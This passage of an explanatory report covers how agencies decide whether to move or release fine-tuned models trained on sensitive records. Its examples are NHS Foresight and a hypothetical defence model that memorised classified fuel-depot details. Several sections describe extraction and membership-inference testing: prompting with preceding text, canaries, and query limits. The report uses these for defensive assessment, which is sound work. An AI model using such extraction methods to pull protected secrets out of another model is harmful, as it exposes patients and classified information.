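Foresight was still paused in 2026, according to medConfidential's *The Adolescent Health Study*. medConfidential is a campaign group fiercely critical of the project, so its interpretation needs some caution, but it quotes a paper that the researchers posted in August 2026. By the time of the pause, they had trained several versions of the model, including one on the full dataset, and had calculated summary figures for its accuracy. They hadn't yet asked to export even those figures, which would have had to pass the usual disclosure check. None of this shows whether the model would reveal anything about a patient.

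The parties also disagreed about whether the records were personal data. In its complaint to the Commissioner, medConfidential (2025) said that NHS England regarded such processing as involving no personal data. If NHS England were right, data protection law would give nobody a reason to test the model. medConfidential later wrote in *Health data research in an AI-enabled world* (2026) that the Commissioner and the researchers accepted that the records were personal data.

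### How a model gets onto a Pentagon network

In the US Defense Department, a senior *authorising official* decides whether a computer system may operate. A model doesn't get an authorisation of its own. Under the guide that DoD published in July 2025, it goes through a process called "Assess Only", and its evidence joins the file of the system that will host it:

1. The team that built the model collects evidence, including where the model came from, how they trained it, what software it contains, and the results of scans and tests.
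2. They recommend how sensitive the model should count as being.
3. They add all this to the host system's file, and a security assessor reviews it.
4. The authorising official decides. If serious problems remain, the official can refuse, or can accept them in writing with a plan for dealing with them.

Adding a model to an authorised system usually doesn't require a new authorisation, unless the official decides that the risk has changed. The agency could therefore move its model to the contractors' network without repeating the whole authorisation process.

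The guide lists membership attacks among the threats to a model in development, but the scans it describes mostly look for known software flaws. These scans could return identical results for the tuned model and its public base, even though only the tuned model had learned to name Karsholt. The agency would have to add its own evidence on retention, and an official who didn't know to ask for it might approve a long file that contains no evidence about whether the model retained the secrets.

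DoD says there is "no one-size-fits-all answer" to which criteria are sufficient. The evidence should make it reasonable for the official to accept the protections and the remaining risk. Each organisation also sets its own risk tolerance, so two officials could read the same file and reach opposite decisions without either breaking the rules.

An official can accept the risk of an imperfect system, but that approval doesn't declassify any information in it. DoD advises teams to involve classification authorities and the data's owners when considering what the combined data might reveal, and the agency should do the same for the weights.

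### Reusing another office's evidence

A second office can rely on the first one's evidence instead of repeating every test. DoD calls this *reciprocity* and encourages it because it saves time and money. The second office must still check that the evidence meets the security needs of the new use.

For the fuel depot model, the software scans and the training history would carry over easily if the file hadn't changed. The extraction results wouldn't cover a recipient who held the weights if the first office had tested what an analyst could get from 100 queries. Its decision to accept a small leak wouldn't carry over if it depended on every user being cleared for secret material.

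Reciprocity therefore works best if the file records which attacks the testers used, how many queries they made, what access they assumed and when they ran the tests. The second office can't reuse a result recorded only as "privacy testing: passed".

### Another office on the same network

Suppose a planning office on the classified network asks for the agency's model. The office's staff have the right clearance, but many have no need to know where the reserve fuel is.

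The most useful evidence here is a comparison of the restrictions on the 75,000 reports with the list of people who will use the model. If everyone in the planning office may read every report, the agency doesn't need to test for leaks. Otherwise, it should ask the model about the restricted secrets directly. Prompting the model with the text before a secret is close to what colleagues could try, since they know how the agency writes its reports and may have seen parts of them.

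An outsider's failure to extract anything counts for little, since these users aren't outsiders. Membership scores usually matter little too, because the planners already know the agency trained the model on its own reports. They do matter when a report's existence is itself restricted, as with an intercepted message.

A leak to a cleared colleague would be a breach but probably not a disaster, and the agency could withdraw the file from government-controlled machines. The planners may even need to know about the radar fault. Testing directly for the listed secrets and logging who asks what could reasonably be enough.

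The model's next destination is still uncertain. The planning office might pass it to a third office where nobody knows about the depot. GRAIMATTER allows something similar in medicine, where a model that moves only between secure facilities may not need the full checks until it leaves them. That works only if the model's history travels with it and somebody does the final check.

### Contractors on an unclassified network

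The contractors would have query access, but the agency must still decide where to store the weights. If it copies them to an unclassified server, the server's administrators have weight access, and so does anyone who breaks in. If the weights stay on the classified network, every answer crosses the boundary and needs a check, and no reviewer could read thousands of answers a day. An official should ask which arrangement the agency plans to use before looking at any test results.

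For a secret on the list, the agency can turn its measurements into a limit on queries. Let q be the chance that the model produces the secret in one answer to the worst prompt that the testers found. If the agency will accept a total risk r, and r is small, the number of such prompts it can allow is about

n ≈ r / q

Suppose the depot's report also gives a ten-digit grid reference, which a model would almost never produce by chance. If q is one in a million and the agency accepts a 1% risk, it can allow about 10,000 such prompts, and it should be able to see from its logs whether anyone is approaching that number. If q is one in a thousand, it can allow only ten, too few for a service with hundreds of users.

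A proof of differential privacy would also help with the depot if the agency had trained the model that way. The model will probably fail the tests for the radar fault. If it does, the agency could remove the fifty reports and retrain it. Unlearning deserves the most credit in the contractors' case, since they can't retrain the model, but testers should also try prompts that include examples.

Low membership scores add little reassurance, because most contractors have neither the reports nor the model's probabilities, which they would need to run a membership test. A contractor may still find a prompt that extracts more than the testers' prompts did, and for secrets that weren't listed for testing, the agency has only the rough estimate from its canaries.

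The official should also ask what would happen if somebody stole the weights. If the agency couldn't tolerate the consequences, the file doesn't belong on that server, however well the query tests went.

### Weights that anyone can download

Once the weights are public, the agency can't limit queries or withdraw the model, so neither failed attacks nor unlearning is enough to justify release.

The decision would rest mainly on evidence that the new model was trained from a clean checkpoint on approved documents, without using the old adapter. The agency should still run the attacks, because they can reveal a mistake. If the model ranked Karsholt first among 10,000 villages, something would have gone wrong with either the documents or the records. If the attacks found nothing, that would add only a little to the case for release.

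"Approved" also has to mean something stricter for a public model. The 20,000 documents that the agency cleared for its contractors may include material that is unclassified but not public, such as maintenance procedures or staff lists. If the agency wouldn't publish the documents themselves, their approval for contractors doesn't cover a public model trained on them.

Even then, the records may be incomplete, and the model may infer the depot from approved paperwork. The agency could reduce the second risk by leaving out whole subjects, such as fuel transport, but this would make the model somewhat less useful.

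### Refusing to release tested models

Some people would refuse any release that relies on tests. medConfidential argues that researchers should test a medical model inside the secure environment and take out their findings instead of the model. Its example is the RECOVERY trial, which showed that the drug dexamethasone helped certain Covid patients. Other doctors can read, check and dispute a finding like that, but they can't do so with a model file of several gigabytes that may contain patient data.

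A flat refusal has practical advantages too. A facility can apply it without hiring a machine-learning expert, and patients can understand it. It also removes the temptation to keep retesting until a model passes. If a leaky model has a 5% chance of passing a test by luck, a team that tests twenty slightly different versions, each with a fresh set of canaries, has a 64% chance of at least one pass. An office that accepts test results should therefore ask how many versions failed first.

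But refusal also has drawbacks. Ritchie and colleagues warn that facilities may become unfit for purpose if they refuse this kind of work, and GRAIMATTER found that some already barred machine learning because they didn't know how to handle it. Real World Data Science describes a concern that the NHS will at some point find it cheaper to buy a health model from abroad than to train its own. Such a model might suit British patients less well, and the NHS would know less about its history.

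Exporting findings instead of models works well for much medical research, but it doesn't help the agency, whose model drafts reports and has no finding to publish. The argument against irreversible release is weaker for the planning office, where the agency can log every query and withdraw the file. The case for refusing release is strongest when the weights would be public and the only evidence for releasing them is that attacks failed.

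Keeping a model inside doesn't settle every objection either. NHS England never proposed to let Foresight's weights out, and the project stopped anyway.
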